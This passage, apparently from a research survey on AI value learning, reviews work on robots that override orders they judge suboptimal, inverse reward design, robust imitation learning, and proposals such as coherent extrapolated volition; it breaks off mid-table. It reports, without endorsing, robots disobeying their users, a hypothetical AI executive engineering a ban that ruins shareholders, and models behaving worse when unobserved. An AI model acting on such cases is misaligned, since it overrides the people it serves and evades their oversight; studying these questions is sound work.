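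Theorem 2 applies to any robot that acts on an estimate of θ that converges on the truth. In the long run, the robot's advantage approaches its maximum, the difference in value between perfect orders and the orders the human really gives. This is because the robot takes the best action whenever its estimate is right, and the chance of a wrong estimate shrinks towards zero while the loss from one is limited. Obedience approaches the share of orders that were optimal. For the car with two hypotheses, the advantage approaches 0.2 and obedience approaches 80%.

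The best robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning that they always order the best action (Theorem 3). If the human never errs, each order is the best action under every θ that the robot has not ruled out, so it is also best on average. Conversely, if the best robot always obeys, its advantage is zero. Its advantage also approaches the largest possible value, so that value must be zero and the human's orders leave nothing to improve. This second direction assumes that the human's behaviour does not change over time and that the robot did not rule out the true θ at the start.

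Milli and colleagues also simulated noisily rational humans. Each choice was among ten actions, each described by ten features, and the program drew both the features and the human's weights from a normal distribution. They set the human's rationality to a β of 0.5 in this report's notation (2 in theirs, which uses the reciprocal). The robot used the maximum likelihood estimate of θ, the weights that make the observed orders most probable, ignoring any prior expectations. Its advantage rose to the maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed only the optimal orders. They also varied how noisy the human was, over as many as 500 steps. With noisier humans, the robot could eventually gain more, but it gained more slowly because each order was weaker evidence.

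### When the robot's model is wrong

All three theorems assume that the robot has an accurate model of the human. Milli and colleagues studied two kinds of error in that model: misjudging how rational the human is and using the wrong list of features.

Misjudging a person's rationality doesn't change what a robot that uses maximum likelihood does. The error multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The best robot of Theorem 1 also takes prior expectations into account, so the same error can change its decision. Suppose the car had started with odds of 10 to 1 for speed, because most owners prefer it. If the car assumes that orders are 80% accurate, the four orders shift the odds to 1.6 to 1 for safety. If it assumes 60%, the odds are still about 4.4 to 1 for speed after the four orders.

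A wrong list of features can do more damage. Milli and colleagues gave the robot anywhere from 1 to 20 features when the human cared about ten. With extra features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, and it still reached the maximum advantage. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

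The robot with missing features disobeys because it follows an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. With only one feature, the best action is always the one with the most or the least of that feature, so the robot would refuse eight of the ten possible orders, however good the human's reasons. The car that doesn't account for lateness makes a similar mistake when it treats a sensible order as an error.

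Milli and colleagues use this refusal as a warning sign. They prove that a robot using maximum likelihood will follow the human's first order whenever some set of weights could justify it. A robot with an adequate list of features should therefore follow almost any order considered on its own. In their test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it would have refused more than a few, it keeps obeying; otherwise it begins to use its own judgement. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. But a robot would still pass the test if the human consistently erred in one direction, because a set of weights that values the error can justify every order.

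Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Extra features, maximum likelihood and an initial period of obedience all help them do so. The theorems give good reason to think that total obedience has drawbacks, but the simulations cannot show whether a robot could do better with real people, who, as the paper acknowledges, are not noisily rational. Later work has examined how accurate the model of the human has to be, and Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, has objected that describing human error correctly is the hard part of the problem.

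### Teachers with different blind spots

A learner may not need a full account of how people err. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. If a driver is within 10 points of the best score, the learner can discard every reward function under which that driver would fall more than 10 points short. It repeats this for every demonstrator and keeps the reward functions that remain. Kim and colleagues prove that this can identify a reward close to the right one even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the demonstrators together rule out enough wrong ones.

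They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which offered a shortcut to the goal. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and took the best route that ignored the others. They scored each inferred reward by how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best behaviour under that reward, so a lower score is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The score for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators do most often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

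The result matters because each demonstrator's errors are systematic. The learner can correct them because another demonstrator knows each portal. If nobody had used a particular portal, the learner could not have told from the evidence whether it was worth using. The method also depends on the limits someone declares for the demonstrators, because the learner may discard the true reward if a limit is too strict. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, which requires some other way to tell good performance from bad.

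### Planning for the worst reward

Even with a correct error model and unlimited demonstrations, many reward functions usually fit the data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) notes that this holds for all the standard error models, and that these functions can lead to different behaviour in a new setting. Years of driving on dry roads may reveal very little about how the driver would want a car to handle ice. A learner could pick one of the functions arbitrarily, average over them, or choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable one.

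Researchers call a learner robust if it prepares for the worst, but methods with this aim can start from very different evidence. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire start with a demonstrator, whom they call the expert, and a list of features. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights that are never negative and add up to one. An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng matched the expert's total for each feature. This guaranteed that the learner would do almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire instead look for the policy, or way of behaving, that achieves

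v* = max over policies, min over w, of [w · μ(policy) − w · μ(expert)]

where w is the list of weights and μ is the total of each feature that a policy can expect to accumulate, with later steps counting for less. The formula describes a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst relative to the expert. The value of the game, v*, is the improvement that the learner can guarantee.

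The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least. Suppose an expert driver scores 60 for safety and 50 for speed. Policy A scores 70 and 55, so it is at least 5 points better than the expert whatever the weights. Policy B scores 90 and 48, so it is 2 points worse if only speed counts. The learner chooses A, although B is better for anyone who gives safety more than about a quarter of the weight.

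Syed and Schapire prove that v* is never negative. John von Neumann showed that the value of such a game is the same whichever side moves first. If the opponent fixes the weights first, the learner can respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. The learner is certain to beat the expert when some policy has a higher total than the expert for every feature. To find a good policy, their algorithm starts with equal weights, computes the best policy for them, and shifts weight towards the features where this policy gains least over the expert. It repeats the last two steps many times, then chooses at random among the policies it has found.

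The experiment used a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features that rewarded speed and penalized collisions and driving on the grass. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The imitator in the table is Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which behaved just like the expert in both cases.

| Expert | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
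|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert and imitator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Syed and Schapire's learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert and imitator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Syed and Schapire's learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Syed and Schapire's learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner got the same results from the bad expert as from no expert, which suggests that its good driving came from the features, since someone had already specified that speed is good and collisions are bad. The fast expert seems to have made the learner less safe. The learner had to match that expert even if only speed counted, so it had to drive fast, and it still hit other cars.

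This method needs no model of the expert's mistakes, because it uses the expert only as a standard to beat. But the learner can exceed the expert only to the extent that someone has already specified the sign of each feature, that is, whether more of it is better or worse. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure of a sign to include both the feature and its negative. If designers do this for every feature, however, any departure from the expert is a loss under some set of weights, so the guaranteed improvement falls to zero and the learner mimics the expert.

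### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Sometimes a designer does write down a reward function, but with only certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive straight through lava if that is the shortest way. They propose that the robot treat the function as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it:

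P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the true reward that a robot following the stated function would earn in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. This is the noisily rational rule again, where the choice is which reward function to write. The robot applies the rule in reverse to work out which true rewards are plausible.

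Alice's environment had no lava, so a function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her leaving it out of her function. In an approximate version of the method, the robot computes how it would behave in Alice's environment if it followed her function. It then treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

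Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious, because if it maximized expected reward, it would act as though the average of the plausible functions were certainly correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it draw a sample of plausible functions and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. They tested this on maps that were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. When two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, it headed for a target that both recognized. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no indicator for lava. It still largely avoided lava when the designer's reward used the raw measurements, but did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

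The method assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind, and that the true reward is among the candidates it considers. It also assumes a simple model of the designer's errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic, biased errors as future work.

Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the reward functions. Suppose route A earns 10 points and route B earns 8 under one plausible reward function, while A earns 2 and B earns 3 under another. The worst result is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the robot chooses B. If both routes earn 20 more points under the second function, B still beats A by one point there, but the worst results are now 10 for A and 8 for B, so the robot chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several ways to fix the zero point. If every function gives the robot's starting position a value of zero, the robot tends to stay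 where it is when in doubt. If the zero point is the average behaviour in the designer's environment, the robot tries to behave as it would have there. The second option worked best in their tests, perhaps because the new maps resembled the old ones. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

### What caution costs

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss good things as well as bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method lets the user choose how cautious the learner should be. It maximizes

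λ · (average result) + (1 − λ) · (average of the worst results)

over the plausible reward functions, where λ (lambda) runs from 0 for the most cautious learner to 1 for one that considers only the average. "The worst results" might mean the worst 1% or 5%.

In one test, the learner decided when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but carried a small risk of very high costs. The learner never replaced anything with λ at 1, but with λ at 0 it always replaced parts in the machine's oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Values in between greatly reduced the worst losses while slightly lowering average performance.

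In another test, a demonstrator crossed a grid using only white squares, which left it unclear how bad the red squares were. The most cautious learner avoided red altogether when it measured its losses relative to the demonstrator, but took a shortcut through a red square when it looked only at its own total. It took the shortcut because white squares might be bad too and the way round was longer.

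A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), points out that a cautious learner can stay close to the demonstrator where it is unsure of the reward and depart where it is confident. It can then outperform the demonstrator without taking large risks on what it doesn't know. This works only if its confidence is justified, and a wrong error model can make the learner confident in the wrong reward.

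Caution can even improve average performance when a learned reward is unreliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512, because larger pools contained more odd answers that the reward model wrongly scored highly. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When it predicted poorly, the answer was probably unusual, so they lowered that answer's score. This raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1%.

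On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the same penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. But choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1%, so using the learned reward lowered accuracy on these tasks. Typical answers are safe only if they tend to be right, and a learner that always prefers them will reject better answers that are unusual. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that keeps selected answers close to the model's usual output.

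Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions. The robot can tell from its uncertainty that the stated reward does not determine the value of lava or gold, and the designer's answer would be further evidence for it to interpret.

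## The case for learning how the teacher's feedback should be read

The learner would have to interpret the designer's answer too. The learners described so far interpret feedback by a rule that someone chose in advance, usually one that assumes the teacher is noisily rational, and most of them cannot discover that the rule is wrong. Some researchers think neither the feedback nor any fixed way of reading it should be final. Someone would still have to choose where the learners they propose start, but these learners would then revise their reading as they go, guided by the teacher's corrections, by the concepts behind the teacher's values, or by what the teacher would conclude after long reflection.

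### Learning correct usage from speakers who make mistakes

Abram Demski's essay sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, which opens with *Learning Normativity* (2020), makes the broadest proposal. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, the sort of thing people convey with the word "should". His main example is a child learning a language. The child hears slips of the tongue and reads misspelled words, yet learns to tell correct usage from mistakes. Children pick up some errors, but they also learn that errors should be avoided.

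Most people learn their language even though it is hard to say what makes usage correct. Frequency is a good guide, but some mistakes are common. Rules help, but fluent speakers cannot state all the rules they follow, and the ones they can state have exceptions. Speakers can usually tell whether a sentence sounds right, but they sometimes misjudge. Demski concludes that all of these are evidence of correct usage but none of them defines it.

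The example also clarifies what it means for a learner to surpass its teachers. Suppose a system trained on ordinary people's writing made no spelling mistakes, argued more soundly than those people and got more facts right. They could recognize the improvement by their own standards, even if none of them could write as well.

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda, object that language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and what makes writing compelling is not an extension of the rules of grammar. They think a system could outperform people at many separate tasks without approaching one ideal. Another reader pointed out that usage changes over time. Demski replied that even if English stopped changing today, its speakers couldn't state all its rules. The reviewers' objection limits where the example applies. A learner can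 still exceed its teachers where they share a standard, as they largely do for spelling, but where their standards conflict, someone has to choose between them.

### What the learner should be able to revise

Demski's first requirement is that the learner treat all feedback as fallible. It could do this by giving each label a fixed weight, as the self-driving car did with its owner's orders, so that enough contrary labels can reverse a conclusion.

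Demski also wants feedback to be reinterpretable, so that the learner can revise its estimate of how reliable a label was or what it meant. If the learner discovers that the teacher gave some labels just before lunch, when this teacher does no better than chance, it should disregard them. Words can also mislead. "Weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad, and people who say they don't understand a proposal often mean that they don't endorse it. In a follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he argues that a learner must be able to reinterpret feedback to account for people's systematic biases.

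Demski's next requirement is learning at all levels. A learner has beliefs about what the teacher values, about how feedback reveals those values, and about what makes one way of reading feedback better than another. The levels continue with no natural end, and each has its own specification problem. Demski doesn't expect anyone to write a perfect scoring rule for any level, so he wants every level to stay open to correction. People can give explicit feedback on only a few levels, so the learner has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. For example, preferring simple explanations is a good rule of thumb at almost every level.

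Finally, the teacher should be able to correct the learner's reasoning as well as its answers. Suppose a learner concludes that "good" means whatever makes the teacher press the approval button. The teacher cannot correct this by pressing the button more carefully, because the learner's theory already predicts every press. But the teacher could tell the learner that this way of thinking about approval is wrong.

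Standard Bayesian learning handles such corrections poorly. Suppose a learner gives 50% credence to a faulty hypothesis, 30% to a close variant with the same fault, and 20% to a sound alternative. If the teacher rules out the first, the learner rescales the other two to total 100%, and its credence in the faulty variant rises to 60%. The teacher would have to find and reject every bad hypothesis separately. Demski wants the learner to work out which kinds of hypothesis the teacher rejects. An added overseer could learn to judge hypotheses, but the teacher would then have no way to correct the overseer's own reasoning.

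### Recursive quantilizers

To show that these demands were not impossible, Demski sketched a design built from quantilizers. A quantilizer is an optimizer designed to limit the harm from errors in its scoring rule. It needs a scoring rule, a fraction, and a source of proposals that are rarely disastrous, such as a model of what people normally do. If the fraction is 5%, it picks at random from the top-scoring 5% of proposals. This makes a disaster at most 20 times as likely as it would be if the proposal were drawn directly from the source. If one proposal in 10,000 is disastrous, the risk is therefore at most 1 in 500, however inaccurate the scores are. An ordinary optimizer would always take the top-scoring proposal, which might be a disastrous one.

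This protection depends on choosing all three ingredients well. Demski's design learns them, using quantilizers to choose the ingredients of other quantilizers:

1. Start with a large mix of packages. Each contains an answer to the user's request, a scoring rule, a source of proposals and a fraction.
2. Draw three packages at random. Take the scoring rule from one, the source from another and the fraction from the last, and run a quantilizer with them. Its proposals are themselves packages, so it produces a new package.
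3. Build further packages from the new ones in the same way. After five rounds, each package depends on 3⁵ = 243 draws from the original mix.
4. Stop when another round would no longer change the overall mix. Draw one package from it and give the user its answer.

The final mix depends on the starting mix, and many starting mixes would lead to something useless or harmful, so the learner spreads its credence over possible starting mixes and adjusts it in response to feedback. If the teacher rejects an answer, the learner lowers its credence in the mixes that tend to produce packages with that answer. The teacher can also object to a scoring rule or a source of proposals. Scoring rules can inspect the code of other packages, so the teacher can train them to mark down suspicious reasoning. Packages of the same kind appear in every round, so one correction affects all the levels. But this would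 take an enormous amount of computation, because the learner has to run the whole procedure many times to find out where a starting mix leads.

Demski admits that the design fails two of his own demands. The more serious failure concerns reinterpretable feedback. Someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the learner's credences, and that translation stays fixed. The learner may get better at interpreting other evidence about values, but not at interpreting what the teacher tells it directly.

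The other failure is that some of the reasoning can escape correction. Harmful packages in the starting mix could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle faults, and then drop out of the mix themselves. Feedback on the final mix could not correct them. The teacher could reject them individually in the starting mix, but the learner would not generalize from those rejections. Demski's only remedy was to restrict the learner to starting mixes that are already stable, and he didn't know how to find such mixes without running code that might be harmful.

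The designers therefore still choose the quantilizing procedure, the learner's initial credence in each starting mix, and how feedback is translated. One reader suggested that the learner instead start by assuming that someone is trying to communicate. In the word game Codenames, for example, a player who hears the clue "blue" can reason that a partner who meant "sky" and "water" would have said something like "weather", so "sky" and "sapphire" are more likely. The learner could treat even its own source code as a message from its designers, and so recognize some of their programming errors as errors. Demski worried that this would lock in one model of communication. The reader largely agreed, and conceded that there was essentially no theory showing that a learner could move beyond that model.

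### Whether a good-enough reading is enough

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that people could give the feedback Demski's design relies on. He observed that people thinking in general terms often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. For example, someone might sincerely tell a learner to take instructions literally, then object as soon as it did. Shah also thought it risky to collect all the feedback at the start, as the idealized design does, because people give better feedback when they can see what the learner is doing.

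He also questioned whether learning at every level was necessary. A learner with a decent grasp of what it means to be helpful or to accept correction might interpret feedback well enough to produce good outcomes without getting everything right. He suspected that the noisily rational rule works mainly because it treats feedback as uncertain, rather than because it describes people accurately. If so, modest improvements to the rule might bring most of the benefit.

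Shah was more sympathetic to another of Demski's aims, that a system should do as well as people could make it do given the limits of human reasoning. Anyone who could say what a better method would do differently could tell the system, which would take this into account. This aim requires the system to respond well to criticism from the start, but not to find the one right way to learn. The reviewers of Demski's agenda note that a learner able to judge its own reasoning would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and that different learners of this kind might not reach the same conclusions.

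### Extending values to cases nobody has judged

A teacher's feedback may also fail because the teacher has never considered a similar case. Stuart Armstrong has worked on this problem under several names. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *18*), he calls it concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to circumstances it was not made for. Physicists had to do this with "mass" when they adopted special relativity, and people do it when they decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

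Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* gives a moral example in which an AI chief executive has learned to raise its company's share price. The AI begins making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The teddies are supportive companions and make their owners more popular. As the AI planned, the public objects, the government bans further production, and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with worthless shares but the only such teddies in existence.

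Judging whether the shareholders are better off means weighing their new benefits against the money they lost. Judging whether making the teddies was wrong is harder, because hardly anyone has a settled view about such beings. People have to reason from practices they already have views about, such as keeping pets, employing servants and using human tissue. Armstrong accepts that their verdict may depend on which comparison comes to mind first. But he thinks people seldom extend their values to new cases in disastrous ways, and that a powerful AI would need the same skill because it would constantly consider plans as strange as this one.

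In 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme to build that skill, now called value generalisation. He distinguishes the skill from what existing systems do. In naive generalisation, a system keeps applying whatever pattern it learned. For instance, an image classifier whose training photographs showed every wolf on snow may classify any animal on a light background as a wolf. In guided generalisation, people watch for such failures and correct them, so the judgement comes from the people. Armstrong's goal is explicit generalisation, in which the system itself extends its concepts reliably and acts on the result.

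In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) considers this harder for values than for facts, because values have no ground truth to test against. A system can test its factual concepts by predicting what will happen, and drop any that prove useless. Scientists refined the concept of heat, for example, and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force. But a system whose goal is to prevent human suffering cannot discard "suffering" just because physics does not need the concept. It has to decide what counts as suffering in a world it now describes differently, and observation cannot settle that moral choice.

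The programme has three parts. A system must first notice that a case is unfamiliar in a way that matters to people's values. Moving a robot six centimetres to the right is normally trivial, but it matters a great deal if a cat is between the robot and the wall. The system must then work out which features of the case are relevant, and finally reach a decision and improve it in response to criticism. Armstrong expects the first part to be useful on its own, since a system that recognized such cases could stop and ask.

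To show what current models lack, Armstrong adapted the story of the philosopher Diogenes, who is said to have mocked the definition of a human as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. He asked the language model Claude Fable 5 about someone who seizes a "fellow" by the neck and argues that he isn't human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model identified the allusion, but its answer still treated the fellow as a person and didn't mention that he might be a chicken. A commenter replied that someone looking at a chicken takes in far more information than a few words convey. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this problem, but he expects such descriptions to fail elsewhere. One deliberately misleading question is weak evidence for either view.

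Another commenter doubted that the skill was missing. The commenter argued that language models learn their values from human writing, so they should be able to extend those values to about as wide a range of situations as people can, and become uncertain where people would. The commenter added that the models would also inherit human failings, such as behaving worse when nobody is watching, and that later training could damage what they had learned. Against this kind of optimism, Armstrong argues that a system can know what people would choose without having that as its goal. He thinks that if AI systems do learn to generalise well by themselves, it becomes more urgent to build good values into them early.

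Readers also asked what the research would involve and how anyone could verify the results. Armstrong declined to give full details of his plan, but said that with a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm to implement it, researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that a system extends human values at least as well as any person would. The programme has not yet produced that theory. An earlier algorithm gives some encouragement, because it separated "tank" from "dark" after learning from pictures in which every tank appeared under a dark, cloudy sky. Armstrong cautions that an ordinary model with enough pictures could pass the same test without generalising in his sense.

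Armstrong discusses other people's proposals for avoiding the problem in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested that an AI could limit itself to actions that people would clearly find acceptable, and otherwise do nothing. Armstrong objected that an ordinary-looking explanatory video might persuade a viewer only because its colours happened to hypnotize them. Byrnes answered that he meant an AI that has learned the concept of being helpful and following norms, not one that tries to earn approval. It would check its whole plan against that concept, including the parts that nobody else can see.

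Shah suggested that a well-motivated AI could ask people what they want, and ask how to phrase the question if the wording might affect the answer. Armstrong replied that an AI has to understand people's values to know when to ask, and how to ask without manipulating them. A commenter countered that one person can help another without knowing what the other would value after long reflection, and could even help an alien by studying how it thinks and acting cautiously in the meantime. Armstrong doubted that a person could understand a sufficiently strange alien. If the commenter is right, an AI needs good intentions and the ability to learn about people, but not a full theory of how to extrapolate their values.

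In Armstrong's programme, the designers supply the initial values, including keeping people informed and in control, and the algorithm that extends those values. He hopes to base the algorithm on how people extend values. He acknowledges that the same research would make AI more capable in general. The case for it also rests, he acknowledges, on a judgement call that these varied difficulties are one problem and that researchers should tackle it directly.

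### Extending the teacher's own reflection

People also revise their values by learning and thinking, so a learner might try to predict where that process would lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who decides to take box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take A but his volition is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

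Yudkowsky extends this idea beyond missing facts. He asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. An AI that could examine Fred's mind might find that he really acts out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that without the hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Killing Steve would then not be part of Fred's volition. The phrase "developed further together" matters because people form their values partly by arguing with and influencing one another.

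Such predictions become less reliable the further they go. Yudkowsky distinguishes *spread* (the prediction could come out in many ways), *muddle* (a person's wishes contradict each other) and *distance* (the conclusion would be hard to explain to the person as they are now). He wants all three to weaken a positive instruction more than a warning. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, that is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but it may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

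The AI would act on wishes that cohere across humanity, considering how strongly people hold them as well as how many people do. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about starting with rules of this kind, because a requirement to compromise could make it too hard to replace them with better ones.

He intended the scheme only as a beginning. The programmers write an initial procedure, which has to work well enough to find out what procedure humanity would want instead. The AI can then rewrite its procedure, replace it with something different or shut itself down. A later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, describes the aim as finding the stable views that humanity might reach on reflection and replacing the AI's code with whatever has the most coherent support among them.

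Yudkowsky would start with the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive today, taken collectively. He prefers this to granting each individual's extrapolated wishes separately, which would require the programmers to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. A collective procedure could later include chimpanzees or give individuals full control, but he thinks an individual procedure could never become a collective one. He accepts that the programmers would still have great influence, because they would be the ones choosing to leave matters to humanity, and because different initial procedures might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard.

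Yudkowsky also considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. But a good future might appal a judge from the present, the way much of modern life would have appalled an American in 1800. He left open whether the AI would need such a judge.

He does not recommend that people extrapolate each other's judgement in this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, that disagreement is final, because humans predict each other too unreliably and are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions. But even an AI with no urge to interfere would have to predict people far better than they predict each other before the argument from unreliability stopped applying to it.

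### Values defined by deliberation

Yudkowsky left the method of extrapolation largely unspecified. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define one precisely. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining what is good through a process that would discover it, instead of describing it directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea like this:

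U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

U is a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible world w. In Christiano's version, the process that defines U is a simulation of a particular person's brain, with a computer to help the person think. The simulation runs long enough for the person's views to settle, and U is whatever utility function the person finally specifies.

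Nobody would have to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, which is critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. This is a definite number, and although nobody could count that far, people can be sure that it is more than a million. Similarly, an AI might be confident that the person would reject a world in which everyone had died, without knowing U exactly.

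Christiano and his readers have raised several difficulties. An AI might become powerful before it could reason well about such an abstract definition. It would then have to rely on approximations, and it is hard to say what makes an approximation of such a long process valid. The person at the end of the process might be very unlike anyone who has ever lived. One critic worried that the simulated person might try to predict what the AI would do. The AI could then influence the person's conclusions by how it chose to behave, and might steer the person towards a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

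Christiano presented the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he never considered it an adequate solution. Its designers would choose the person, the setting, the tools and the stopping point before the AI began to act. Within the simulation, the person could reconsider any value or method of thinking. But if years of isolation distorted the person's judgement, U would still be whatever they specified, and nothing in the definition would make that a mistake.

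## The objection that the specification problem has only moved

Each of these proposals requires its designers to make a choice that they cannot check against the teacher's data. Sceptics conclude that the specification problem has only moved from the learner's goal to a less visible part of the learning method.

A learner that extrapolates relies on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Only this bias determines, for example, whether a robot learns from the ranked walks to go as far as it can or to stop at six metres. A learner that infers the preferences behind people's mistakes relies on its error model. The car whose model left out lateness, for example, treated a sensible order as a mistake. If a learner can revise how it interprets feedback, someone has to specify how it should interpret feedback about its interpretations.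 And if a person's values are whatever they would conclude after long reflection, someone has to choose the conditions in which they reflect.

Moving a problem can still be progress. Before calculators, people multiplied large numbers by adding their logarithms, which moved the difficulty to printing accurate tables and made each calculation much easier. The sceptics therefore need to show both that something always remains to be specified and that specifying it is no easier than stating the values directly. They have a very good case for the first claim, but the second rests more on judgement.

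### A complete record of behaviour is not enough

Christiano posed a version of the problem with no practical limits on data or computing power. The learner has a table of everything a particular person would do after any sequence of experiences, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

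His argument is that accuracy, the usual standard for a model of a person, cannot show a learner how to do better than that person. The table is already perfectly accurate, and a learner that acts on it will do exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, the learner must discard some of the behaviour and keep the rest. Suppose the table shows that someone skips dental check-ups, works late most evenings and keeps lending money to a brother who never repays it. It does not indicate which of these habits are mistakes, and accuracy cannot settle the question, because every way of dividing the behaviour into aims and mistakes predicts the same table. Only the error model makes the division, so everything the learner achieves beyond imitation comes from that model.

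Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving, but doubts that they work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most principled answer to "what is this brain optimizing?" may be reproductive success, which nobody wants the learner to pursue. He thinks a full description of human error is unlikely to be easier to write than one of human behaviour. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science would show that the question is badly defined.

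One reader suggested deriving people's errors from their limited computing power. For example, someone might have to say whether a distant digit of π is even, knowing they will be shot in the foot if they get it wrong, and guess incorrectly. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally would conclude that this person wanted to be shot. If it instead assumes that people get easy decisions right and hard ones wrong, it would look at what the person does when simply offered the choice, and conclude that they want to keep the foot. Another participant agreed that people are limited reasoners, but said the proposal depends mostly on the learner's initial assumptions about which goals and ways of reasoning are likely, and nobody knew how to write those assumptions down.

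### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the difficulty a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. The result is a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

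p(R) = π

The learner is given π and has to infer p and R. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces π regardless of the reward function.

Take a person who makes one choice each morning, whether to smoke, and always smokes. At least three kinds of explanation fit.

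| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Predicted choice | How to help this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Smoke | Supply cigarettes |
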